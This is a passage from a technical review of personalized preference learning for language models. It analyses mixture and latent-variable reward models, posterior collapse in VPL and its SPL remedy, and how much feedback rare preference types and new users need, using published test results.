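In practice the model has to learn the rare type's reward from the same users it is trying to identify, and an inaccurate reward makes each comparison weaker evidence of a user's type. Suppose the model estimates that rare-type users pick the answer their type favours on 30% of disputed pairs, when the true rate is 80%. Majority users pick that answer 20% of the time. The average evidence per disputed comparison is then 0.30 nats, and a rare-type user needs about 93 comparisons to reach even odds.

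A worse starting point can make the evidence favor the majority's reward, even for rare-type users. If the second reward is blank, giving every answer a 50% chance, it predicts a rare-type user's disputed choices better than the majority's reward does, by 0.64 nats each. But it predicts the undisputed choices worse, by 0.19 nats each, and there are five times as many of them. The majority's reward therefore predicts the user's choices better by a total of 0.32 nats for every six comparisons, so extra feedback from the ten users would assign them more firmly to the wrong type.

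Even with both rewards exactly right, users' choices don't fully identify their types. At 36 comparisons each, every majority user still has a small probability of belonging to the rare type, and together the 990 of them supply 43% of the total weight behind that type's reward. This would do no harm with unlimited users, because the weight goes mostly to those whose choices happened to resemble the rare type's, but with only ten rare-type users it makes the refitted reward more sensitive to chance.

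*Meta-learning for mixed linear regression* (Kong, Somani and colleagues, 2020) gives theoretical results for types that provide numerical answers instead of comparisons. If the rarest type has prevalence p, the number of examples needed from each user grows only with log(1/p), while the number of users needed grows as 1/p in two stages of the algorithm and as much as 1/p² in another. To reduce the error in the rare type's weights to ε, users of that type must together supply about d/ε² examples, leaving out logarithms. This is the same √(d/N) error as in separate training, so discovering the type automatically doesn't reduce the feedback needed to learn its reward.

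*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) analyses comparisons from users of r equally common types, each following the Bradley–Terry model. When there are about as many items as users, roughly r² comparisons per user are enough to cluster nearly everyone correctly, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 types at 1% each, that is about 10,000 comparisons per user. This number is sufficient for one algorithm and may be far more than necessary. Separating 100 small types is also harder than separating one small type from one large one.

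*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) allows types of unequal size. For a fixed error in the rewards, its bound on the number of users grows at least as 1/p², where p is the type's share of users, so going from a 10% type to a 1% type multiplies the bound by at least 100. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) uses a different model of how people rank items, and its bound is a polynomial in (1/p)^(K²), where K is the number of types. With two types and a 1% prevalence, (1/p)^(K²) is 100 million. All these bounds describe how much data is enough in difficult cases, and none gives a usable number for a real dataset.

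In the main test of EM-DPO, each simulated user had 32 comparisons, close to the 33 in the example, but the preference types were much more common than in the example. Chidambaram and colleagues drew answers from national opinion polls in four countries and created 1,500 training users. For each country, they reported the model copy that suited it best.

| Country | Share of users | Shared model's accuracy | EM-DPO | Separate models, countries known |
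|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

The smallest group gained 2.9 points, but two of the other three lost accuracy. The paper lists 256 evaluation examples. Even if each country had that many, the standard error of a single accuracy would be nearly three points, so the table doesn't show a clear benefit. EM-DPO produced larger reward gaps between chosen and rejected answers, but these can reflect greater confidence without better ranking. The British group had about 225 users and 7,200 comparisons, so the test provides little evidence about a type with ten users.

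### Too few types

The developer has to choose K, usually without knowing how many types exist. Suppose the 990 majority users were really two large types that often disagreed, and the developer set K = 2. *Theoretical guarantees for EM under misspecified Gaussian mixture models* (Dwivedi, Hồ and colleagues, 2018) shows for some simple mixtures that when the model can't represent the true population, expectation–maximization converges to the closest mixture it can represent. Closeness depends on the fit to all users, so the two rewards would fit the two large types, and the ten minority users would be assigned to whichever type they resembled more. Their γ could be close to 100% even if that type's reward fit them poorly, because the formula only compares the types in the model.

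A missing rare type also leaves little trace in the average loss. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a lower limit on the extra loss of a single reward when the population is a mixture. As stated, the limit is always zero if both answers come independently from the same language model. It averages each type's choice probabilities over random pairs before comparing the types, and by symmetry that average is one half for everyone. The same argument works for individual pairs, however, where it gives an extra loss of at least

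2ρK × (variance of the K types' choice probabilities),

with ρ the smallest prevalence. In the population of 1,000 this is 0.0006 nats per comparison, and the actual extra loss is 0.0014. A developer who chose K by average loss on held-out data could easily miss it.

Setting K too high is safer than setting it too low. Shen and colleagues trained mixtures on a dataset with nine criteria for judging answers, such as clarity and humour. Accuracy was lower with one or five rewards and stable with larger numbers, since the surplus rewards received little weight. But with more rewards, it took more labelled examples to match them to what a user wanted. MiCRo also penalizes unequal weights to stop one reward from dominating, and that penalty works against any type whose true share is 1%.

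Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of types, K, using a validation set with extensive feedback from a few diverse users. Four types looked best on both of their datasets, although one dataset was built with three. This approach can detect a rare type only if at least one validation user holds it. Detection also depends on how groups are counted. In a simulation with ordinary numerical data, *Model-based clustering based on sparse finite Gaussian mixtures* (2016) found a component holding 2% of the data by counting every group that stayed occupied during fitting. Counting only groups with large weights would probably have missed it.

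### What one comparison per user can't reveal

More users don't always help. If each user makes a single comparison, some populations look exactly alike however many people take part. Statisticians say that the types are then not identifiable. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Let half the users have weights β and the other half −β, so that they want exactly opposite things. If z is the difference between two answers' rewards for the first half, the share of all users who prefer the first answer is

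½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The same happens for every pair of answers. A population of people with no preferences at all would produce identical data.

A choice among three answers can separate the two populations. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards 1.39, 0 and −1.39 for half the users, and −1.39, 0 and 1.39 for the other half. Each user chooses an answer with probability proportional to e raised to its reward.

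| Users | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 76.2% | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Second half | 4.8% | 19.0% | 76.2% |
| Whole population | 40.5% | 19.0% | 40.5% |
| Indifferent population | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Every two-way comparison here still splits evenly. But when users choose among all three options, few pick B, because it is nobody's favourite, and this shows that the users disagree.

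The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, says that one choice among three or more answers per user determines the whole distribution of weights, given infinitely many users. It assumes that

- the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the multi-answer version of Bradley–Terry;
- the answers' features vary freely in every direction around zero;
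- extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages to determine it;
- the prompts and answers a user sees are independent of the user's weights.

The last assumption fails when people write their own prompts, since what they ask about may depend on what they like.

The second assumption also matters, because three-way choices from a short fixed list of items can be ambiguous. Oh and Shah describe two different populations, each with two equally common rankings of four items, that give identical results in every three-way comparison. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that with two types, even complete rankings of three items aren't enough in general to identify the mixture. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, shows that when the types' shares are known, this ambiguity occurs only for exceptional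 combinations of rewards.

Identifiability also doesn't establish how many users are enough. If only 1% of users held the reversed rewards in the table, 19.0% of users would choose B from the three answers, while a single reward fitted to the two-way choices would predict 19.8%. Detecting that difference would take on the order of 10,000 three-way choices.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities. Two had exactly opposite preferences, and each of these made up 30% of users. Every user made one choice. With two-way choices, EM-DPO predicted the opposed groups' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, about the same as a shared model. With three-way choices, its accuracy was 58.4% for both groups, far below the 76–77% reached by models trained with the types known. A three-way choice also carries more information than a two-way one, so identifiability doesn't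 explain all of the improvement.

Three-way preferences are a necessity, as the paper's subtitle calls them, only when each user makes very few comparisons. The paper notes that enough varied two-way comparisons from one person determine that person's weights, although the number required grows with the number of features. The mixture model needs fewer comparisons from each person because it only has to tell a few types apart.

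MiCRo shows that single comparisons can still be useful when the data has enough structure. It treats each comparison as if it came from a newly drawn type and doesn't link comparisons by user. On the nine-criteria dataset, it learned ten rewards, and the best one for each criterion averaged 92.1% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a single reward. But Shen and colleagues used the test data to pick the best reward, and each criterion supplied roughly 9–14% of the training pairs, so none was rare. When a small network instead chose the weights from a written description of the criterion, accuracy averaged 82.2% and was lower than the single reward's on three of the nine criteria. Training that network took 50 labelled examples per criterion.

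### Repeated questions, abstentions and linked answers

An even split on a question can arise because people disagree, because each person answers at random, or because nobody has a preference and the form forces a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish these cases, and work out what would. Letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference. Asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement. If the two answers count as +1 and −1, and τ is the variance between people in their average answer, then

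(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement between one person's two answers) = τ/2.

This assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first.

On a disputed pair in the population of 1,000, two random people disagree 32.7% of the time and one person's repeated answers disagree 32.0% of the time. This gap of 0.7 percentage points would be 18 points if the two types were equally common. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 17,000 repeated answers to that one question. In their synthetic tests, Saravanan and colleagues recommend personalizing when τ exceeds 0.15. A 1% type can't raise τ above 0.04, even if its members are perfectly consistent and always oppose the majority, so its preferences would be treated as noise under this threshold. A mixture model has an advantage because it combines evidence from many questions answered by the same user.

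In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study how much such links between answers help when training one language model for everyone. They prove that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to identify the response with the highest average reward across users. Knowing that the same person made two comparisons is enough to estimate how much rewards vary between people, which allows an approximate correction to direct preference optimization. The two comparisons can be about different prompts if a model can generalize from them.

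Collecting a judgment from every preference type on every pair has limited benefit. Shirali and colleagues give a training loss that finds the correct average reward from such data, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that with more than three types, no loss that learns the average directly can use the other pairs and still be correct. Their alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the results. In a test with three equally common types, training on unanimous data raised reward models' agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers obtained that data by drawing new judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

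### One model for all the types found

A system may also have to answer people whose type it doesn't know. For these people, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the K copies into one language model, trained to minimize the largest regret of any type plus a penalty for drift. A type's regret is its expected reward from its own best model minus its expected reward from the combined one. After each round, the algorithm gives more weight to types with high regret and retrains on comparisons from their likely members.

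MaxMin-RLHF instead maximizes the reward of whichever type has the lowest. Bradley–Terry rewards are defined only up to an additive constant, so which type has the lowest reward can depend on an arbitrary choice of constants. Regret avoids this problem because it is a difference between rewards, so the constant cancels. Shirali and colleagues reject the lowest-reward rule for a similar reason and recommend the average reward over all users, which would give the ten rare-type users 1% of the weight.

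On the opinion polls, the largest regret was 1.73 with the combined model, 3.18 with an ordinary shared model and 3.54 with an equal mixture of the copies. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. The algorithm computes regret only for the types the mixture has found. If the mixture has merged the ten users into the majority's type, they have no regret term of their own, so training can't adjust for how badly the model serves them.

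## Latent user variables and how they stop carrying information

A latent-variable model replaces the mixture's fixed list of K rewards with a reward that depends on a vector of numbers, z, inferred from a user's comparisons. Because z can vary continuously, a user with rare preferences could get an unusual vector even if no one planned for that preference type. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an influential version called Variational Preference Learning (VPL). Its main weakness is posterior collapse, a training failure that leaves z with no information about the user, so the model acts like a single reward model shared by all users.

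### Inferring a vector from comparisons

VPL trains two neural networks together, an encoder and a decoder. A language model converts each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The encoder takes the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers from a user's comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for every entry of z. These define a Gaussian distribution, q, which should be narrower when the comparisons are more informative. The decoder takes a new answer's embedding and a value of z drawn from q, and outputs a reward r(x, a, z). The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that the user chooses one over the other.

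Training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) + β × KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. In the second, p is the prior, a distribution over z that is the same for every user, typically with mean 0 and variance 1 in each entry. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from the prior. An entry with mean μ and variance s² contributes ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats. A mean of 1 with a variance of 1 adds half a nat, and a distribution equal to the prior adds nothing. The penalty weight β sets how much the predictions must improve to offset each nat.

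The penalty discourages the encoder from giving each user a precise vector that fits their known choices but doesn't help predict new ones. But the encoder can avoid the penalty entirely by outputting the prior for every user. Then z is random noise, and the decoder predicts best if its rewards don't depend on z.

A trained encoder can process a new user's comparisons in a single pass without retraining, but a rare type of user still needs similar users in the training data.

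### Tests with one to eight comparisons per user

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on language with two kinds of simulated dataset. In Pets, the model compares sentences about birds, dogs, cats and rabbits. Both types of user like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. They disagree on one of the six possible pairs of animals, the same proportion as in the population of 1,000.

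The other datasets come from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 pairs of answers with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user ranks answers by one of these scores. UF-P-2 has two types of user, one ranking by helpfulness and the other by honesty, and UF-P-4 has one type for each score. The researchers removed pairs on which all the types agreed. The table gives results for reward models based on GPT-2.

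| Dataset | Comparisons given per user | Shared model's accuracy | VPL's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 1–4 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 1–4 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | 8 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-4 | 2–8 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

With Llama 2 7B, a larger language model, VPL scored 76.4% on UF-P-2 and the shared model 47.2%.

These comparison counts are low partly because the comparisons were unusually informative. In Pets, the encoder received only choices between cats and dogs, and the simulated users answered consistently, so a single comparison identified the user's type. A user comparing random pairs of animals would need six comparisons on average to reach a disputed one. In UF-P-2, all eight comparisons were disputed and came from a fixed survey of 100 questions. A rare-type user in the running example would need about 48 ordinary comparisons to supply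 eight disputed ones.

VPL still predicted better than the shared model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices given to its encoder. Reversing half of them removed all information about the user, and VPL then matched the shared model. When all users were of one type and wanted the same thing, VPL did no worse than a shared model, scoring 77.2% compared with 77.0%.

None of the language tests included a rare type of user. The shared model's 63.3% on disputed Pets pairs suggests that the smaller type made up about 37% of the data. In a simulated household task, a robot had to put a bowl in each user's preferred place, and most of the five users ranked the desk first. The shared model followed this majority, while VPL recovered all five rankings. However, each user supplied a fifth of the preferences. In a larger version with 100 users, each supplied about 1%, and VPL again did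 much better than the shared model. But everyone ranked the same five places. Any complete ranking was rare, but many users probably agreed on which of two places was better, and the encoder could learn from all of them.

The language tests also used little or no penalty. Its weight β was 0.0001 on Pets and zero on both UltraFeedback datasets, so on UltraFeedback the encoder could place users anywhere in the latent space without penalty.

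### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often collapses. Posterior collapse was already familiar from other models with an encoder and a decoder, but they write that nobody had previously identified it in preference learning. They propose two causes:

- Human feedback is noisy, and compressing long, varied texts into one vector is difficult. Early in training, z is therefore unreliable, and the decoder learns to predict without it.
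- The decoder receives the full prompt and answer, which are often enough to predict most choices, so it has little to gain from z.

To detect collapse, they count active units, the entries of z whose mean has a variance above 0.005 across users. If no entry is active, every user gets the same distribution. They trained VPL on two Llama 3 language models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, using up to eight comparisons per user. The table shows the average share of active units over three runs.

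| Penalty weight β | UF-P-2, 3B | UF-P-2, 8B | UF-P-4, 3B | UF-P-4, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.00003 | 14% | 91% | 0% | 0% |

On UF-P-2, the smallest penalty weight produced complete collapse with both language models, while a weight ten times larger mostly avoided it. The encoder's difficulty in finding a useful signal explains these results better than the penalty for sending one, because a smaller weight should prevent collapse if the penalty alone caused it.

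Active units don't guarantee better predictions. On UF-P-2 with the 3B model, 88% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for a shared model. The vectors varied between users, but the variation barely helped the decoder.

Differences between the datasets may help explain why VPL did so much worse here than in its original tests. Kim and Kim's version of UF-P-2 has 55,636 training samples, whereas the original kept about 4,000 pairs for each of the two types. The sizes of their datasets suggest that every type supplied the same number of samples. If the types were equally common and disagreed on every pair, a shared model couldn't beat 50%, so its 62% accuracy implies that many pairs were undisputed. Adding undisputed pairs makes z less useful on average, because the decoder can predict those choices without information about the user.

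### Reversing every choice

Kim and Kim also tested whether z responds to a user's preferences. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in each of a user's comparisons and gave the reversed data to the encoder. This data represents a fictitious user whose preferences are the opposite of the real user's. If z carries information about preferences, it should change.

They ran this test on Pets during training. With the 3B model, the encoder's means for the real and reversed users moved apart until each was roughly the negative of the other, while the variances stayed the same. With the 8B model, both the means and the variances ended up almost identical, which indicates collapse. However, VPL's average accuracy with the 8B model was 75.3%, well above the shared model's 60.7%, so z must have carried some information in at least some of those runs.

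Another check compared the decoder's predictions given the user's own z with its predictions given random noise from the prior. Under VPL the difference was negligible throughout training. The encoder's means and variances initially differed from the prior's but soon matched them.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that an encoder can distinguish a rare type from the majority. A user with fully reversed preferences disagrees with the majority on every pair, whereas the ten rare-type users disagree on one in six. An encoder could respond strongly to a complete reversal and still give rare-type and majority users the same vector.

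Counting active units has a related problem. Suppose an entry of z takes one value for all majority users and another for all rare-type users. If the rare type makes up 1% of users, the two values must differ by more than 0.71 for the variance to exceed 0.005. If the two types are equally common, a difference of about 0.14 is enough. The measure could therefore count an entry as inactive even though it separates the rare type perfectly. It could also count many entries as active because they describe differences within the majority.

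### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), uses the reversed users during training. It needs no extra feedback because the reversed comparisons come from the existing ones. SPL changes VPL in three places.

**Guidance for the encoder.** An additional loss rewards the pattern from the successful Pets run. If μ and ℓ are the encoder's mean and log-variance for a user, and μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the reversed user, it equals

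½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. If the encoder gives both users the same nonzero mean, the first part takes its largest value, 1. Kim and Kim set η to 0.1 and multiply the whole loss by 0.00001, so it influences training only weakly.

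A single Gaussian has one peak and a simple shape, so SPL makes the distribution more flexible with an inverse autoregressive flow, which shifts and rescales the vector in each of two steps. The encoder also outputs a second vector, c, to control these steps. If c′ is its value for the reversed user, then ½(c − c′) changes sign when the choices are reversed and ½(c + c′) doesn't. SPL computes the shift from the first and the scale from the second. Kim and Kim prove a tighter upper bound for this design than for an ordinary flow on how far the transformed vectors depart from the mirror pattern. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller departure, so the experiments are better evidence for the design.

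**Stronger conditioning in the decoder.** VPL joins z to the answer's embedding and feeds both into the decoder, while SPL uses z to rescale and shift each number in the embedding. SPL is meant to change the reward substantially when the preference signal is clear and keep it close to the shared model's when the signal is uncertain.

The next table compares accuracy at the penalty weight Kim and Kim chose as relatively stable for VPL, 0.000003.

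| Dataset and language model | Shared model | VPL | SPL | SPL's active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 93% |
| UF-P-2, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 97% |
| UF-P-4, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| UF-P-4, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 96% |

SPL also reached 100% on Pets with both language models. It did not collapse at any of the penalty weights tested, and training took about 1–2% longer. Its gain over the shared model was 4–5 points on UF-P-4 but only about one point on UF-P-2, so preventing collapse doesn't by itself produce much personalization.

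Removing parts of SPL shows which ones matter. On UF-P-4 with the 8B model, the flow alone gave 59.1% accuracy and 11% active units. Adding either the guidance or the new conditioning raised accuracy to about 62.1% and active units to above 90%. With the guidance and conditioning but no flow, collapse was complete. The conditioning mattered more when Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices, close to the 20% inconsistency in the running example. With the 3B model, full SPL still scored 61.4%, but removing the conditioning lowered this to 58.1%, even though 80% of the units remained active.

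SPL also lost most of its advantage when users gave less feedback. With two to four comparisons per user on UF-P-4, its accuracy with the 3B model was 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for the shared model. VPL also scored 56.9%, even though 31% of its units were active.

### Why a rare type is easier to lose

The population of 1,000 can illustrate how rarity affects the trade-off in VPL's loss. Suppose both types' rewards are known and z only has to indicate a user's type.

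To separate the types completely, the encoder must place them in different regions of the latent space. The penalty is lowest when each type's region has a probability under the prior equal to the type's prevalence. A rare-type user then costs ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats and a majority user costs ln(1/0.99) = 0.01 nats. Averaged over everyone, the cost is at least

0.01 × 4.61 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.056 nats per user.

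The benefit of knowing each user's type is the resulting reduction in prediction loss, which is 0.00137 nats per comparison when averaged over all users and comparisons (rounded to 0.0014 earlier).

If the objective sums the prediction loss over a user's comparisons and β is 1, complete separation lowers the total loss only when 0.00137 times the number of comparisons exceeds 0.056, which takes about 41 comparisons per user. If the objective instead averages the prediction loss, the benefit stays at 0.00137 however many comparisons there are, so separation lowers the total loss only when β is below 0.00137/0.056, or about 0.024.

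| Prevalence of the smaller type | Minimum cost per user, nats | Average gain per comparison, nats | Comparisons needed (summed, β = 1) | Largest β that pays (averaged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.0321 | 22 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.0121 | 27 | 0.037 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.00137 | 41 | 0.024 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 0.00014 | 57 | 0.018 |

Rarity has a moderate effect on these thresholds because it reduces both the loss and the gain. A type that makes up 1% of users needs about twice as many comparisons as one that makes up 50%, although its average gain is 23 times smaller.

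The thresholds are for complete separation. With the summed loss and β = 1, an ideal encoder could lower the loss with fewer comparisons than the thresholds require by separating users partially, moving each one only as far as the evidence justifies. With 24 comparisons per user, four of them disputed, this would lower the loss by only about 0.003 nats per user, out of a total of about 12. With the averaged loss, partial separation can't lower it at any β above about 0.03.

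Poddar et al. and Kim and Kim both use the averaged form in their equations, which weighs the average loss per comparison against the user's whole penalty. With this form and β set to 1, the standard value for a summed loss, separating out any of the types in the table would fail to lower the total loss. In VPL's simulated robot and navigation tasks, β varied between 0 and 1 during training, but both papers' language experiments used much smaller values, at most 0.0001, or about 1/240 of the limit for a 1% type. At such values, separating even the ten rare-type users from everyone else would lower the total loss.

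VPL nevertheless collapsed on UF-P-4, where each type seems to have made up a quarter of the data. So the penalty can't be the whole explanation, and how much a better z would improve predictions probably matters more. Training adjusts the encoder in proportion to that improvement, which for a 1% type is small compared with everything else the networks are learning. Kim and Kim trained on batches of 64 samples from UF-P. If each sample was one comparison by a random member of the population of 1,000, only about one batch in ten would include a disputed comparison by a rare-type user. The decoder could become good at predicting the majority's choices long before the encoder received a consistent signal about the rare type. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of the experiments tested it by varying prevalence alone.

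### Carrying uncertainty into the reward

A model could also account for the uncertainty in its estimate of each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, from April 2026, combines VPL's encoder with the shared base rewards of methods such as LoRe. Its method, variational reward factorization (VRF), represents each user and each base reward as a Gaussian distribution in the same space.

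VRF encodes each comparison as a Gaussian with its own mean and variance, and multiplies these Gaussians together, which gives more weight to comparisons with smaller variances. It then computes the distance between the user's distribution and each base reward's distribution, using their means and standard deviations. Base rewards closer to the user get larger weights, and the weights add up to one.

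To predict a choice between two answers, VRF calculates the reward gap under every base reward. If m is the weighted average of these gaps and v is their weighted variance, the predicted probability is

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

When the base rewards disagree and several have substantial weight, v is large and the prediction moves towards 50%. Suppose a disputed pair has a gap of 1.39 under the majority's base reward and −1.39 under the rare type's, and the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The model would give the majority's answer a 69.7% chance without the correction and a 66.4% chance with it. If the weights were the probabilities that the user belonged to each type, the correct figure would be 68%.

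The correction divides m by a positive number, so it never changes which answer ranks higher. It can improve accuracy only through training, where it gives ambiguous comparisons less influence. It can also make the predicted probabilities more realistic. On PRISM, the average gap between VRF's confidence and its actual accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a shared model.

Uncertainty about the user affects the reward less directly. If all the base distributions had the same standard deviations, the user's standard deviations would add the same amount to every distance and so would not affect the weights. The rule for combining comparisons also narrows the user's distribution with every comparison, even one that contradicts the rest. A rare-type user whose choices fit no base reward well could therefore end up with a narrow distribution in the wrong place.

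VRF's prior, unlike VPL's, is an equal mixture of the base distributions, and an extra loss keeps those distributions apart. This could help rare types. In the calculation above, a rare-type user incurs a large penalty because that type's region has only 1% of the prior's probability. With K well-separated base distributions, the penalty for a user near any of them is about ln(K) nats, however many other users are there. Moving the ten users to their own base distribution would add almost nothing to the penalty. But one of the base rewards would first have to fit their preferences, and the average gain from doing so is still only 0.00137 nats per comparison.

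The experiments used PersonalLLM, whose users are simulated, and two datasets of real people's choices, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and PRISM. The accuracies below give equal weight to users from the training data and new users.

| Dataset | Shared model | VPL | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 90.4% | 86.6% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per user | 60.9% | 57.7% | 62.9% |
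| PRISM | 60.1% | 59.2% | 61.8% |

VPL did worse than the shared model on all three. The paper attributes this to posterior collapse but doesn't report active units. A fully collapsed model should roughly match a shared one, as VPL did in Kim and Kim's tests. The drop of almost four points on PersonalLLM therefore suggests another problem as well. The vectors may have made the decoder's predictions worse, or VPL's training may have been poorly suited to this dataset.

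Replacing VRF's mixture prior with a single standard Gaussian lowered its accuracy on PersonalLLM from 95.3% to 91.7%. The user types in that test were fairly common. In the most diverse setting, each simulated user's preferences come almost entirely from one of ten existing reward models, so there are about ten types, each making up about 10% of users, or roughly 100 training users.

None of these papers reports collapse separately for users with common and rare preferences. Kim and Kim measure active units over all users together, and the VRF paper groups users by how many comparisons they gave and by how uncertain the model was about them. Zhao and colleagues measured VPL's accuracy for minority users in the PAFO study, but low accuracy can also result from a vector that varies between users without describing what they want.

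## How many comparisons a new user needs in published tests

Most people who use a deployed system contributed nothing to its training data, so a personalized reward model has to work from the few comparisons they make after they arrive. Five recent methods reportedly predict new or lightly observed users better than a shared model does, after three to 50 comparisons per user. Those figures are averages over everyone tested, and none of the tests measures people with rare preferences separately. In the population of 1,000, a rare-type user would usually need far more than three comparisons.

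### How each method adapts

The simplest approach fits a few numbers to each new user and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called PReF. Like LoRe, it gives each person weights for combining a small set of learned base rewards, six or eight in the main experiments. PReF estimates a new user's weights from their comparisons, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Before the first comparison, all the weights are zero, so the model gives every answer the same score.

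A better starting point can reduce the feedback needed. Meta-learning looks for one by repeating the adaptation step many times during training, on users whose other choices are already known. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use it in a method called Meta Reward Modeling, which has only two base rewards. For each training user, the method takes 10% of the comparisons and adjusts the weights by one step:

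w_u = w_0 − α × (gradient of user u's loss at w_0).

Here w_0 is a starting point common to all users, and α is the step size. The method then measures the loss on the user's remaining comparisons and adjusts w_0 and the base rewards to lower it. Training therefore optimizes w_0 for the model's predictions after the step, not before it. A new user's weights come from the same kind of step.

Most training users may have common preferences, so Meta Reward Modeling also gives more weight to users whose preferences it predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ). The threshold τ separates the harder half of users in a training batch from the easier half, and γ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the weight rises with the loss.

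*PerSPL* adds training data without asking the user for more feedback. It takes answers that nobody has compared, which are easy to generate, and scores them with the user's current reward model. It labels the ones with confident scores as liked or disliked, discards the rest, and retrains on the labels and the real comparisons together. However, scores may not be comparable across prompts, because comparisons only fix the difference between two answers to the same prompt. A model could score one pair of answers 101 and 100 and another pair 1 and 0. Both rankings would be right, but the disliked answer in the first pair would score far above the liked answer in the second. PerSPL therefore penalizes pairs whose average score is far from zero. It then uses the user's own comparisons to estimate how likely the user is to choose an answer with a given score.

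Another option is to build the new user out of existing ones. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, link each user to the answers they chose or rejected, and train a neural network on the resulting graph to produce a vector for every user. For a new user, CoPL finds training users who preferred some of the same answers and averages their vectors. Each training user v gets a weight proportional to

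exp(Σ log σ(s_v,chosen − s_v,rejected) / κ).

The sum runs over the new user's comparisons, s_v is the network's prediction of the score v would give an answer, and κ controls how much of the weight goes to the best matches. When κ is 1, the weight is proportional to the probability that v would have made all of the new user's choices.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the user's past comparisons into a language model's prompt. It trains the model to write a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria, then score each answer against that list. The system can repeat this several times and average the scores, and can also add scores based on the histories of similar users.

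### Reported accuracy

The table shows results for new users when a paper reports them separately. If a paper tested several shared models, the table shows the most accurate one.

| Source | Dataset | Users | Comparisons per user | Shared model | Personalized model | Results by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Attributes | 84, simulated | 5, 10, 20 | AUC 10–15% lower, under 10 comparisons | 77%, 83%, 85% (not accuracy) | No |
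| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 131, real | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 67.2% | 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7%, 72.5% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | PRISM | 720, real | 3 | 63.3% | 65.3% | By cluster size |
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | 1,287, real, half of them new | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% | Only for the worst-served |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 40, real, half of them new | 50 | 67.8% | 69.6% | Only for the worst-served |
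| *PerSPL* | PersonalLLM | 200, simulated, half of them new | 9 | 89.0% | 95.5% | No |
| *PerSPL* | HelpSteer2 | 100, simulated, half of them new | 10 | 67.4% | 71.2% | No |
| *PerSPL* | Reddit summaries | 40, real, half of them new | 50 | 64.6% | 70.1% | No |
| *PerSPL* | Chatbot Arena | 38, real, half of them new | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% | No |
| Choi and colleagues | UltraFeedback, two types | 10,000, plus 100 new, simulated | 8 | 62.8% | 63.9% | No, types equally common |
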